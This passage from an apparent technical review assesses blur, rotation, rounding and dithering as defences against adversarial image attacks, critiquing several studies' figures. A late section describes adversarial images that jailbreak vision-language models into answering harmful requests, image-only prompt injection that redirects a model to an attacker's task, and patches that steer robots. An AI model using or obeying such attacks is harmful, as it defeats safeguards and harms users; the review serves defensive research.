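| 4 | 17 | 24 | 34.3 dB |
| 3 | 36.4 | 111 | 27.7 dB |
| 2 | 85 | 602 | 20.3 dB |

Each bit removed by quantisation lowers the quality score by 6 to 7 dB. This prediction is less reliable for images with large flat areas, because all pixels in such an area have the same error. At 3 bits, a sky with the value 109 hardly changes, while one with the value 126 becomes 17 levels darker. No such formula exists for blur, whose score depends on how much fine detail the picture contains.

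Floyd–Steinberg dithering gets a worse PSNR than plain rounding, because each pixel also takes on a share of four neighbours' errors. If these errors are unrelated, the mean squared error grows by the factor

$$1 + \frac{7^2 + 1^2 + 5^2 + 3^2}{16^2} \approx 1.33$$

which costs 1.2 dB. Yet Belousov and colleagues found that dithered images were more faithful to the eye than rounded ones. As Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2026), in *A new Image Similarity Metric*, point out, PSNR works from differences between single pixels and cannot assess texture or shape. They show a pair of distorted images for which both PSNR and SSIM preferred one version, while all five human judges preferred the other.

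SSIM falls when rounding creates false contours. For example, a window of gently changing sky might have a variance of 4, with half its pixels just below a 4-bit threshold and half just above it. Rounding sends the two halves to levels 17 apart, which raises the variance to 72 and lowers the window's SSIM to about 0.65. An operation that replaced the faint gradient with a uniform patch of the same average brightness would give an SSIM of 0.94. In smooth areas, SSIM therefore tends to be higher for blur than for coarse rounding, even where their PSNR is similar.

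### A test of image quality against recovery

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested whether these measures also indicate how well a defence works, using 500 images from Tiny ImageNet. They compared ResNet50 with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two smaller networks designed for devices such as phones and cameras. The smaller networks save computation by using depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately before mixing the channels.

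Mukta and colleagues used images that all three networks had classified correctly, and attacked each network with FGSM at budgets of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attacks did not take the defences into account. They tested blur, rounding and four other operations, but not rotation. Blur and rounding added little time, at 0.15 and 0.02 milliseconds per image, compared with 390 for the fastest network. The table gives the results for ResNet50 at the smallest budget. "Recovery" is the share of attacked images that the network classified correctly after the operation.

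| Operation | Recovery | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.23% | 34.36 dB | 0.9093 |
| Blur (σ = 1), then JPEG (quality 75) | 31.21% | 36.63 dB | 0.9677 |
| Blur (σ = 2) | 29.09% | 34.06 dB | 0.9462 |
| Median filter, 5×5 | 22.08% | 33.66 dB | 0.9356 |
| JPEG (quality 50) | 22.08% | 38.26 dB | 0.9723 |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging | 15.71% | 37.39 dB | 0.9756 |

The PSNR for 4-bit rounding is almost exactly the 34.3 dB predicted from a mean squared error of Δ²/12, where Δ is the rounding step. Blur with σ = 2 had nearly the same PSNR and a higher SSIM, yet it recovered far fewer images.

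Across all settings, the rank correlation between PSNR and recovery was −0.31 on ResNet50 (p = 0.28) and 0.09 on MobileNetV2 (p = 0.76). The p-value for ResNet50 fits a sample of 14 settings, and with so few, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant. A moderate negative relationship is still possible, and would make sense if settings that remove more of the attack also remove more of the picture. Mukta and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the result a statistical disproof of PSNR as a guide to security. But the comparison between blur and rounding does show that two defences with equal PSNR can give very different protection.

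Mukta and colleagues also combine recovery, PSNR and SSIM into a single score, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Rounding to 4 bits came first with 0.70, and the median filter and the shrinking defence came last with 0.55. A defence that left every image untouched would score about 0.50, because it would get full marks for quality. The score leaves out clean accuracy.

Recovery was much lower on the smaller networks. On MobileNetV2, the best result at the smallest budget was 25.99%, for blur followed by JPEG, and all results were below 9% at larger budgets. 4-bit rounding had no advantage over blur on this network, recovering 16.30% compared with 17.62%. On EfficientNetB0, no setting recovered more than 0.6%. Mukta and colleagues attribute the low recovery to depthwise-separable convolutions and propose using preprocessing on such networks to detect attacks instead.

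The operations also made EfficientNetB0 misclassify many unattacked images. Because the study included only images that the network had originally classified correctly, clean accuracy started at 100%:

| Operation | Clean accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 91.8% | 8.2 points |
| Blur, σ = 1 | 74.0% | 26.0 points |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 63.2% | 36.8 points |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 89.2% | 10.8 points |
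| Rounding to 5 bits | 75.6% | 24.4 points |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 57.0% | 43.0 points |

The 5×5 median filter did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 44.8 points. All these losses are somewhat exaggerated, because the test used only images the network had classified correctly, so accuracy could only fall. Even so, the results suggest that an operation with a high PSNR can still do harm. Mukta and colleagues describe images above 40 dB as perceptually lossless, and 5-bit rounding should score 40.6 dB, but the network lost almost a quarter of its correct answers when it was applied.

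### Problems with the numbers

The size of the study's original images limits how far these results apply. Tiny ImageNet's photographs are 64 pixels wide, so the 224-pixel inputs must be enlargements. Each original pixel is 3.5 new pixels wide, and the finest pattern in the photograph repeats every seven pixels instead of every two. A blur with σ = 1 keeps 67% of the contrast in such a pattern, compared with about 1% for the finest detail in a real 224-pixel photograph. The attacker computes the perturbation at the full 224-pixel resolution, so a blur can remove fine perturbations while doing unusually little harm to these pictures, an advantage that rounding doesn't share.

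The attack at the smallest budget, 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, is also tiny. A change of that size is about 0.13 of one 8-bit level and should give a PSNR of 66 dB. Mukta and colleagues report 51.16 dB, which fits a change of one full level in half of the pixel values. The software would produce this result if it dropped the fractions when converting the images to 8 bits, because only the values that the attacker lowered would then change. The more usual budget of 3/255 is about 0.024 on this scale, so the 52.23% recovery rate is weak evidence about attacks of that size.

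The budgets may not match between networks. The PSNR for ResNet50 at a budget of 0.05 is 26.28 dB, the same as for MobileNetV2 at 0.1, and the other values above the smallest budget follow the same pattern, so the same nominal budget seems to have changed pixel values twice as much on ResNet50. This makes the comparison less exact, but it can't explain why ResNet50 recovered better, because a larger perturbation should have been harder to undo.

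For EfficientNetB0, the attacked images had a PSNR of 4.56 dB at every budget. This is a typical difference of about 150 levels per pixel, so the attacked and original images had almost nothing in common. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude the values, but scaling inside a network cannot change the PSNR between images outside it. More likely, one of the images was on the wrong scale, for example because the software clipped pixel values from 0 to 255 to the range from −1 to 1. If the network received such images, this would also explain why the attack succeeded on every image at the smallest budget and why no defence recovered more than 0.6%. In that case, the result would not be evidence about depthwise-separable convolutions.

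A scaling fault could also affect the clean-accuracy losses, even though they do not depend on the attacked images. A loss of 10.8 points from 6-bit rounding is suspiciously large, because the typical error is only about one level. DINOv2 lost no accuracy when Belousov and colleagues dithered its images to 20 levels, a much coarser change. The networks and images differ, so this comparison can't establish whether a scaling fault caused the loss.

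The recovery rates do not follow the study's own formula, which divides by all 500 images and so can give only multiples of 0.2%. The attack on ResNet50 succeeded on 471 images (94.2%), and the reported rates of 52.23% for rounding and 29.09% for blur match 246 and 137 out of 471. They are therefore destruction rates, the share of successful attacks that the defence undid. Rounding restored 49.2% of all 500 images. Accuracy under attack with rounding would be between 49.2% and 55%, depending on how many of the 29 images on which the attack failed were still classified correctly after rounding.

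### Training on transformed images

Part of the loss in clean accuracy occurs because the network was not trained on blurred or quantised images. From ordinary photographs, it has learned to use sharp edges and smooth shading, but not to ignore the false contours that quantisation creates. The processed image may still contain enough information to determine the correct label, and training on images processed in the same way can correct this part of the loss.

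In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo and colleagues first tested five operations on attacked ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops worked best, giving the correct label for 40% to 60% of the images. They suspected this was partly because the network had been trained on randomly cropped and rescaled photographs but not on images altered by the other operations.

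They therefore trained new ResNet-50 networks on images transformed by one of the other four operations: rounding to 3 bits, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and image quilting. Total variation minimisation rebuilds a smooth image from a random selection of pixels, and quilting assembles one from small patches of unattacked photographs. Quilting severely reduced the original network's accuracy on clean images. After retraining, accuracy with quilting was 69.66%, not far below the 76% that the original network achieved on untouched photographs, and accuracy with total variation minimisation was 66.29%.

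Training a network on the output of an operation cannot restore information that the operation removed. In the random-crop defence, each crop covered only about a sixth of the image's area, and accuracy on clean images was 65.41% even though the network had trained on crops.

Accuracy on the attacked images also rose sharply after retraining, but this gain is harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues had computed the attacks on the original network, and a perturbation fitted to one network often works less well on another. When they computed new attacks on the retrained networks, still without taking the preprocessing into account, 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression were weak defences. Retraining had helped the networks classify rounded images more accurately, but it had not made rounding much better at stopping attacks.

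A network trained for one strength of an operation may also do worse at another. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, fine-tuned copies of a network on images compressed to different qualities, with random noise added. Each copy improved mainly at the quality it had trained on, and the one trained at quality 50 did poorly on uncompressed photographs. Zhang and Gao therefore combined the predictions of five networks. Ordinary JPEG compression had reduced clean accuracy from 65.4% to 60.5%, and the combination raised it to 66.5%. This gain did not come from retraining alone, because they had also redesigned the compression to suit neural networks, and averaging several networks often improves accuracy by itself. The defender also has to run five networks on every image.

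For rotation, the equivalent is to add rotated and shifted images to the training set, as Engstrom and colleagues did. Someone who uses a foundation model with frozen weights cannot retrain it, and so has to choose operations that keep images close to its training data. For example, Belousov and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale did little harm to DINOv2 on its own, but combining greyscale with coarse rounding or dithering moved the images too far from the training data.

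## Results against standard attacks that ignore the defence

An oblivious attacker, who does not plan for the preprocessing, is the easiest kind to defend against. Published results still range from almost complete recovery to almost none, sometimes for the same operation on the same images. Much of the difference comes from how closely the attacker fitted the perturbation to an exact arrangement of pixels.

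### Four attacks on ResNet-50

In the 2017 ImageNet study that also retrained networks on transformed images, Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They measured the size of a perturbation by its length relative to the image:

$$\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

Guo and colleagues aimed for an average ratio of 0.06 in their main comparison. For an image with a typical pixel value of 120, this is a change of about 7 levels, more than twice the limit of 3 in some recent tests. They enlarged the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations to reach this ratio, which pushed the images further across the decision boundary and made the test harder.

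Without a defence, FGSM succeeded on 80% to 90% of the images and the other attacks on nearly all of them. Averaging over random crops restored accuracy to between 40% and 60%, while total variation minimisation and image quilting reached 30% to 40%.

These figures are for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Guo and colleagues also attacked the retrained networks directly, still without accounting for the preprocessing. They compared the results with those of a different network that other researchers had trained on FGSM images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

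| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Total variation | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Training on FGSM images | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

Guo and colleagues plotted results for 3-bit rounding without giving exact figures, and judged it a weak defence in this test. Rounding may have done worse than the crops because it disturbs the perturbation less. Each crop enlarges a 90-pixel square to 224 pixels, so a pattern that repeated every two pixels now repeats every five, and the defence averages the predictions for 30 such crops. Guo and colleagues thought that randomness made the difference, since rounding always gives the same output for the same image. But an oblivious attacker does not plan for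 any preprocessing, random or fixed, so unpredictability can't explain the difference here.

The network trained on FGSM images did best against FGSM and failed almost completely against DeepFool, so a good result against one standard attack did not predict results against the others. More recent tests of rotation have the same problem.

### Blur, rotation and rounding in front of DINOv2

Belousov and colleagues tested all three operations on the same model with the same attacks, so the results are comparable. They used the smallest version of DINOv2, which has 21 million parameters, to classify photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. Each attack ran for 50 steps with a budget of 3/255. The blur had σ = 3 and a 9×9 kernel. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

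| Operation | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Horizontal flip | 94.76 | 31.45 | 6.29 | 1.18 |
| Vertical flip | 83.36 | 38.27 | 25.16 | 1.18 |
| Rotation | 82.57 | 49.15 | 36.30 | 3.93 |
| Blur | 90.83 | 88.60 | 86.24 | 69.72 |
| Rounding, K = 3 | 85.85 | 80.08 | 77.72 | 65.66 |
| Rounding, K = 3, then blur | 76.41 | 75.49 | 74.97 | 73.39 |
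| Dithering, K = 3 | 91.74 | 87.81 | 85.19 | 75.23 |
| Dithering, K = 3, then blur | 90.83 | 88.99 | 88.07 | 79.55 |
| Dithering, K = 2, then blur | 89.25 | 88.34 | 87.42 | 80.21 |
| JPEG compression | 94.63 | 52.69 | 16.38 | 2.75 |
| Diffusion model, strong noise | 80.60 | 79.42 | 79.03 | 79.42 |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/763, so the test set apparently contained 763 photographs. Each photograph changes a score by 0.13 percentage points, and chance could move a score near 80% by about 3 points in either direction.

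Blur was the best of the three basic operations. It reduced the number of correct answers by 31 on clean photographs, and PGD then reduced it by only another 17. Rounding to three levels also held up fairly well. It is a drastic operation, and changing the original pixel value by 3 levels crosses a rounding threshold for only about 2.4% of values. Rounding reduced accuracy by 9 points on clean photographs. PGD reduced it by another 6 points, and SIA by 20.

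Rotation seemed partly successful against PGD, where the model classified nearly half of the photographs correctly. Against SIA, the model got only 30 of the 763 right.

Belousov and colleagues do not state the rotation angle. In earlier tests by Engstrom and colleagues, random rotations of up to 30° lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by about 8 points. DINOv2 lost 12 points in the Belousov tests, slightly more than it lost from a vertical flip, so the angle was probably not small. The result may not apply to a rotation of one or two degrees, which should do less harm to clean images but hardly moves the pixels near the centre.

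The results for the flips and rotation are consistent with the idea that misalignment works as a defence only to the extent that the model is sensitive to it. A horizontal flip barely reduced accuracy on clean photographs, and under PGD the model kept a third of its clean accuracy. It kept 46% with a vertical flip and 60% with rotation, but both operations lowered accuracy on clean photographs by more than 11 points. Unlike the flips, rotation also smooths the image slightly through interpolation, which may explain some of its advantage over the vertical flip.

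Blurring the image after rounding had mixed results. With plain rounding to three levels, the blur raised accuracy under SIA by 8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 9. Rounding had already discarded the intermediate shades, and the blur then removed the sharp edges. Dithering preserves the average brightness of each small area, so the same blur lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point and raised accuracy under SIA by 4. With two levels, the blur turned a useless defence into a good one by raising clean accuracy from 27.52% to 89.25%.

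Dithering to three levels followed by a blur scored 79.55% under SIA, and removing strong noise with a diffusion model scored 79.42%, a difference of one photograph. Dithering and blur had a larger advantage on clean photographs, where they scored 10 points higher, and they don't need a second neural network.

### Why rotation fails against SIA

SIA averages gradients over transformed copies of the image, including rotated and flipped ones, so an attacker who uses it has in effect prepared for rotation without knowing about the defence.

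The effect follows from the earlier formula for a rotated perturbation, Rδ · ∇L(Rx). Moving the rotation from the perturbation to the gradient gives

$$R\delta\cdot\nabla L(Rx) = \delta\cdot R^{\top}\nabla L(Rx)$$

where Rᵀ carries the gradient of the rotated image back to the original orientation. PGD aligns δ with the gradient for the unrotated image only. SIA uses an average over N transformed copies:

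$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k^{\top}\,\nabla L(R_k x)$$

A perturbation that follows this average raises the loss in many arrangements of the picture at once. Some of that effect remains even if the gradients for the different arrangements have nothing in common. The sign of the average still agrees with each of the N gradients slightly more often than not, and the perturbation keeps about

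$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

of its full effect in each arrangement. For N = 20, this is 22%. In the linear example, the output would move by about 4 in every arrangement, instead of by 17.7 in one and almost nothing in the rest. Real networks recognise objects in many positions, so their gradients should have something in common and more of the effect should survive.

The calculation also implies that SIA should be weaker than PGD against a model without preprocessing. Belousov and colleagues' results for segmentation and depth estimation are consistent with this. Without a defence, PGD lowered the segmentation score to 10.50 and SIA only to 21.26, while PGD raised the error in estimated depth to 6.41 and SIA only to 4.11. In classification, SIA was almost as effective as PGD, with three of 763 photographs still classified correctly under SIA and none under PGD.

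SIA also did more damage than PGD when the defender used a blur, perhaps again because it averages over misaligned copies. A shift of one pixel reverses the finest patterns, so they tend to cancel in the average, leaving coarser patterns that a blur removes less of. MI-FGSM, which averages only over successive steps, fell between PGD and SIA for all three operations.

### How coarse the levels have to be

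Belousov and colleagues tested dithering with 2 to 20 levels per colour channel. Accuracy under SIA dropped steeply once there were more than three.

| Levels K | Step Δ | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA | SIA, with blur added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 127.5 | 91.74 | 87.81 | 85.19 | 75.23 | 79.55 |
| 4 | 85 | 93.32 | 84.80 | 75.75 | 55.44 | 77.72 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 94.23 | 78.37 | 62.12 | 33.29 | 75.49 |
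| 6 | 51 | 93.84 | 71.30 | 48.23 | 18.35 | 73.39 |
| 8 | 36.4 | 93.71 | 56.49 | 24.90 | 6.42 | 72.08 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 94.76 | 41.68 | 10.88 | 2.10 | 70.64 |

A defender who tested only with PGD could easily choose a method that does much worse under another attack. Dithering to five levels and plain rounding to three levels scored almost the same under PGD, at 78.37% and 80.08%, but dithering was 8 points better on clean photographs and 32 points worse under SIA.

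Guo and colleagues used plain rounding to 3 bits, which gives eight levels. Belousov and colleagues tested plain rounding only at two and three levels, but the result for eight-level dithering suggests that 3-bit rounding would do poorly against SIA. Dithering to 15 levels, close to the 16 of 4-bit rounding, gave 20.45% accuracy under PGD and 0.79% under SIA. Mukta and colleagues' good result for 4-bit rounding against a tiny FGSM perturbation therefore probably does not extend to attacks this strong.

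With a blur added, the number of levels mattered much less, because the blur does most of the work.

### The cost in other tasks

DINOv2 turns an image into a list of features, and small additional networks use these features for different tasks. Besides classification, Belousov and colleagues tested segmentation, depth estimation and retrieval. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. The depth estimation score is the typical error in metres, so lower is better. In retrieval, the system searches a collection for photographs of the same landmark, and the score is highest when all the right ones come first. In each cell of the table, the first number is for clean images and the second is for images attacked with SIA.

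| Operation | Segmentation | Depth error | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.26 / 21.26 | 0.55 / 4.11 | 84.46 / 0.63 |
| Horizontal flip | 79.07 / 23.38 | 0.56 / 3.91 | 85.49 / 4.02 |
| Vertical flip | 57.75 / 23.92 | 0.95 / 3.32 | 46.24 / 1.16 |
| Rotation | 59.49 / 26.32 | 1.16 / 2.40 | 28.55 / 3.69 |
| Blur | 71.16 / 57.53 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 82.08 / 75.08 |
| Rounding, K = 3 | 64.08 / 51.96 | 0.74 / 0.97 | 77.65 / 70.4 |
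| Dithering, K = 3 | 72.97 / 60.83 | 0.59 / 0.87 | 77.12 / 72.03 |
| Dithering, K = 3, then blur | 72.12 / 64.58 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 77.14 / 71.66 |

The harm an operation does to performance varies greatly between tasks. Rotation lowered classification accuracy by about an eighth, but it doubled the depth error and reduced the retrieval score by two-thirds, from 84.46 to 28.55. A classifier gives the right answer as long as the features stay on the correct side of a boundary between broad categories. Retrieval compares the features in detail with those of stored photographs, most of which presumably show upright buildings, so any systematic change can reorder the results. Blur, by contrast, lowered the score by 8 points in segmentation, where the exact position of edges matters, and by only 2 in retrieval.

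In retrieval, horizontal flipping is an extreme example of a defence that works only against PGD. After a flip, the score was 82.02 under PGD, almost the same as on clean images, but 40.47 under MI-FGSM and 4.02 under SIA.

Dithering to three levels and then blurring worked better than blurring alone in segmentation and depth estimation, but worse in retrieval, both on clean images and under SIA. Belousov and colleagues report that dithering came first or second in 15 of 16 combinations of task and attack, counting clean images as one of the attacks. This count overstates dithering's lead because it allows a different number of levels for each combination. They tested colour dithering with nine different numbers of levels, each with and without a blur, so dithering had 18 chances to beat a single blur setting.

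Tuning the blur for retrieval also raised Belousov and colleagues' scores for three-level dithering, from 77.14 to 85.7 on clean images and from 71.66 to 77.3 under SIA. Tuning might also help a blur without dithering, so the comparison at σ = 3 does not show how much dithering adds.

### Larger versions of DINOv2

Larger models were no safer without a defence. Belousov and colleagues repeated the retrieval test on versions of DINOv2 with 86 million and 300 million parameters, and every attack reduced the score to below 1.6 when images were not preprocessed. However, the larger models handled dithered images much better.

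| Operation and images | 21 million | 86 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean | 84.46 | 88.17 | 88.91 |
| Dithering, K = 3, clean | 77.12 | 85.23 | 88.58 |
| Dithering, K = 3, SIA | 72.03 | 82.76 | 88.85 |
| Dithering, K = 3, then blur, SIA | 71.66 | 83.85 | 83.18 |
| Dithering, K = 20, then blur, SIA | 74.80 | 82.00 | 79.60 |

With three-level dithering, the largest model scored the same under SIA as on images that were neither attacked nor dithered. It scored slightly higher on attacked dithered images than on clean dithered ones, which must be chance, so differences of this size mean little.

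Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence becomes more effective as the model grows. This held for three-level dithering without a blur, but with a blur the largest model did no better than the middle one. They suggest that large models tolerate the dots that dithering produces, so a blur only removes useful detail. With 20-level dithering followed by a blur, which is nearly the same as a blur alone, the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one.

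The improvement may not carry over to the other operations. Belousov and colleagues did not report results for rotation or plain rounding on the larger models, which they tested only on retrieval.

### Questions about pictures

PaliGemma, the question-answering model, combines a frozen image encoder with a language model. Belousov and colleagues attacked only the encoder, changing its output as much as possible without aiming for any particular wrong answer. This is a weaker attack on the final answers than the one on DINOv2's labels. Without a defence, PaliGemma still answered 82.44% of yes/no questions correctly under PGD and 70.97% under SIA. The table again gives accuracy on clean images, then under SIA.

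| Operation | Yes/no | Numerical | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.94 / 70.97 | 72.69 / 32.44 | 77.12 / 32.70 |
| Blur | 90.98 / 87.92 | 56.89 / 52.08 | 66.88 / 61.48 |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 92.29 / 88.33 | 62.88 / 55.90 | 69.22 / 62.15 |
| Dithering, K = 5 | 94.21 / 85.47 | 67.78 / 53.60 | 73.35 / 57.63 |
| Diffusion model, strong noise | 82.50 / 82.25 | 43.13 / 42.70 | 50.88 / 50.39 |

Blur lowered accuracy most on questions with numerical answers, such as how many people are in a picture, from 72.69% to 56.89%. PaliGemma receives images 224 pixels wide, and this blur halves the contrast of any pattern that repeats about every 12 pixels, so small objects close together can merge. Dithering to five levels lowered accuracy on these questions by only 5 points and gave slightly higher accuracy than blur under SIA.

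Blurring also made captions worse. Their score, which compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in human descriptions, fell from 24.85 to 18.75. Under SIA, the score was 5.79 without a defence and 16.53 with the blur.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many images are adversarial. If a defence costs C points of accuracy on clean images and gains G points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share q of attacked images satisfies

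$$q > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

For SIA, Belousov and colleagues' figures give the following thresholds:

| Task | Operation | Cost C | Gain G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, classification | Blur | 4.1 | 69.3 | 5.5% |
| DINOv2, classification | Rounding, K = 3 | 9.0 | 65.3 | 12% |
| DINOv2, classification | Rotation | 12.3 | 3.5 | 78% |
| PaliGemma, numerical questions | Dithering, K = 3 | 9.8 | 23.5 | 29% |
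| PaliGemma, numerical questions | Blur | 15.8 | 19.6 | 45% |

Blurring every image sent to PaliGemma would therefore reduce the number of correct numerical answers unless nearly half of the images were adversarial. Under PGD, which does less damage to the undefended model, the threshold rises to 72%. This calculation counts all errors equally. Someone who fears a wrong answer chosen by an attacker more than an ordinary mistake would accept blurring even if a smaller share of the images were adversarial.

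### Harmful requests, hidden instructions and robots

Some attacks on vision-language models target the model's behaviour rather than its description of the picture. In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) computed images that lead a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. On Qwen-VL, the attack succeeded for 92% of the requests with the unblurred image, 9% after a 3×3 blur and 3% after a 5×5 blur.

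Such a narrow blur probably worked because the attacker had fitted the perturbation too closely to exact pixel values and positions. Shrinking the perturbation can't explain the result, because a 3×3 kernel reduces unstructured noise to no less than a third of its amplitude. At the study's default budget of 16 levels, more than 5 would remain, which is above the budget that Belousov and colleagues allowed. Other results in the study support the first explanation. Cropping the image to 90% of its size and enlarging it again reduced the attack's success rate to 7%, while weak random noise, which leaves the perturbation in place, reduced it only to 91%.

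Li and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 3 points for these rates, which is what chance would produce in 100 independent yes-or-no outcomes. But they designed each adversarial image to work for many requests, so the outcomes are not 100 independent tests of blurring. The rates also don't measure how well the model answers ordinary questions about blurred pictures, and PaliGemma's losses suggest that blurring could make those answers substantially worse.

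Attackers can avoid this fragility without knowing which defence is in use. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a model would carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. They optimised the perturbation over several versions of each image, including a rotated and a blurred one. A random rotation is therefore less likely to stop it than to stop a perturbation fitted to one orientation. Rotation failed against SIA for the same reason. With a budget of 16, the attack succeeded 66% of the time on average against models other than those used to compute the perturbation.

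An attacker can also put an object in front of the camera. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used natural-looking patches in a robot's field of view to make it perform an action the attacker chose. They report that the attack remained effective under common input transformations.

A patch covers only a small part of the image, but no perturbation budget limits how much it changes the pixels there. Rounding to 3 bits erases most changes of 3 levels, but a patch can change a pixel by more than the 36 levels between rounded values. Blur is also less suited to these patches than to fine noise, because Han and colleagues found them smoother than patches computed directly from pixel values.

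Tests on robots also need a different baseline from tests on classifiers. Han and colleagues counted every failed task as a successful attack, but one of their robot models failed 23.5% of its simulated tasks with no patch in view and 39.5% with a harmless patch. Even a defence that removed all of the patch's adversarial effect would therefore leave an apparent attack success rate well above zero.

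## Using the three operations to detect attacks

The defences described so far try to recover the right answer from an attacked image, but a detector only has to identify the image as attacked. It runs the model on the original image and on a blurred, rotated or quantised copy, and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ too much. If they are similar, the system returns the output for the original image, so the operation doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images that pass.

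The right response to an alarm depends on the application. Xu and colleagues suggest that a drone could return to its base, or an online service could identify the client who sent the image. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of the field by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), calls such detectors consistency-based. Most of the tests below used an oblivious attacker, who ignored the detector.

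### Measuring the difference and setting a threshold

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If p is the list of probabilities for the original image and q the list for the transformed copy, the L1 distance between them is

$$\lVert p-q\rVert_1=\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

It is 0 when the lists are identical and 2 when each has a probability of 1 for a different class. The table shows three invented cases for a photograph of a panda, with the probabilities for panda, gibbon and lemur in that order.

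| Image | Original | After rounding | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Attacked, label restored | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.70, 0.22, 0.08 | 1.46 |
| Attacked, label still wrong | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 1.60 |

In the last row, rounding turned one wrong label into another. A defence that tries to recover the correct label fails here, but a detector would easily flag the change.

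The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, so the defender does not need to know which attacks to expect. Suppose the defender computes the distance for 200 clean images and tolerates a 5% false alarm rate. The threshold is then the eleventh-highest distance, which ten images exceed. If this is 0.80, the detector flags both attacked images in the table. If the defender tolerates only 1%, the threshold rises to the third-highest distance. If that is 1.50, the detector misses the first attacked image.

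An operation that disturbs clean images a lot makes a poor detector because it raises the detection threshold. In Xu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs, the threshold was 0.35 for rounding to 5 bits, 1.44 for 3 bits and 1.99 for 1 bit. The share of successful attacks detected rose from 61% at 5 bits to 75% at 3 bits, then fell to 8% at 1 bit.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues call their method feature squeezing. They tested rounding to between 1 and 5 bits, median filters with 2×2 and 3×3 windows, and non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area. They did not test Gaussian blur.

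Xu and colleagues used eleven attacks. Three were FGSM, its iterated version and DeepFool. Six were versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, combining three measures of the perturbation (L∞ size, L2 size and the number of changed pixels, L0) with two choices of target class. The last two were versions of JSMA, an older method that also changes few pixels. They ran each attack on 100 images per dataset, but left out DeepFool on MNIST and JSMA on ImageNet. They then added an equal number of clean images, used half of the data to set a threshold for 5% false alarms, and tested on the other half.

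A defender seldom knows which attack to expect, so they combined several operations and used the highest of the resulting distances. These were the best combinations:

| Dataset | Network | Operations | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Seven-layer network | 1 bit; 2×2 median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5 bits; 2×2 median; non-local means | 84.53% | 4.93% |
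| ImageNet | MobileNet | 5 bits; 2×2 median; non-local means | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The detection rates count only attacks that had fooled the network. The detectors also flagged 20% to 25% of the failed attempts, which could give an operator early warning of an attack. Xu and colleagues describe the false-alarm rates as around 5%, but the rate on ImageNet was well above that. They also chose the combinations based on results against these same attacks, so the detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

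Rounding and smoothing detect different attacks because they remove different kinds of change. On MNIST, the iterated FGSM changed about half of the pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding to 1 bit erases most of these changes, and it detected 98% of the images, whereas a 3×3 median filter detected 11%. The L0 attack changed about 5% of the pixels, some of them from black to white. Rounding can't undo a change that large, but a median filter removes isolated specks. The 3×3 filter detected 89% of the L0 images aimed at the next class in the list, compared with 56% for rounding.

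On ImageNet, detection rates varied more between attacks than between operations. The table gives these rates in per cent. The two Carlini-Wagner attacks used the next class as the target.

| Operation | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 5.7 | 2.2 | 31.0 | 95.7 | 47.3 |
| 4 bits | 3.8 | 8.9 | 38.1 | 91.5 | 72.7 |
| 2×2 median | 35.8 | 42.2 | 71.4 | 89.4 | 98.2 |
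| Non-local means | 20.8 | 46.7 | 54.8 | 93.6 | 67.3 |
| Best combination | 43.4 | 64.4 | 78.6 | 91.5 | 98.2 |

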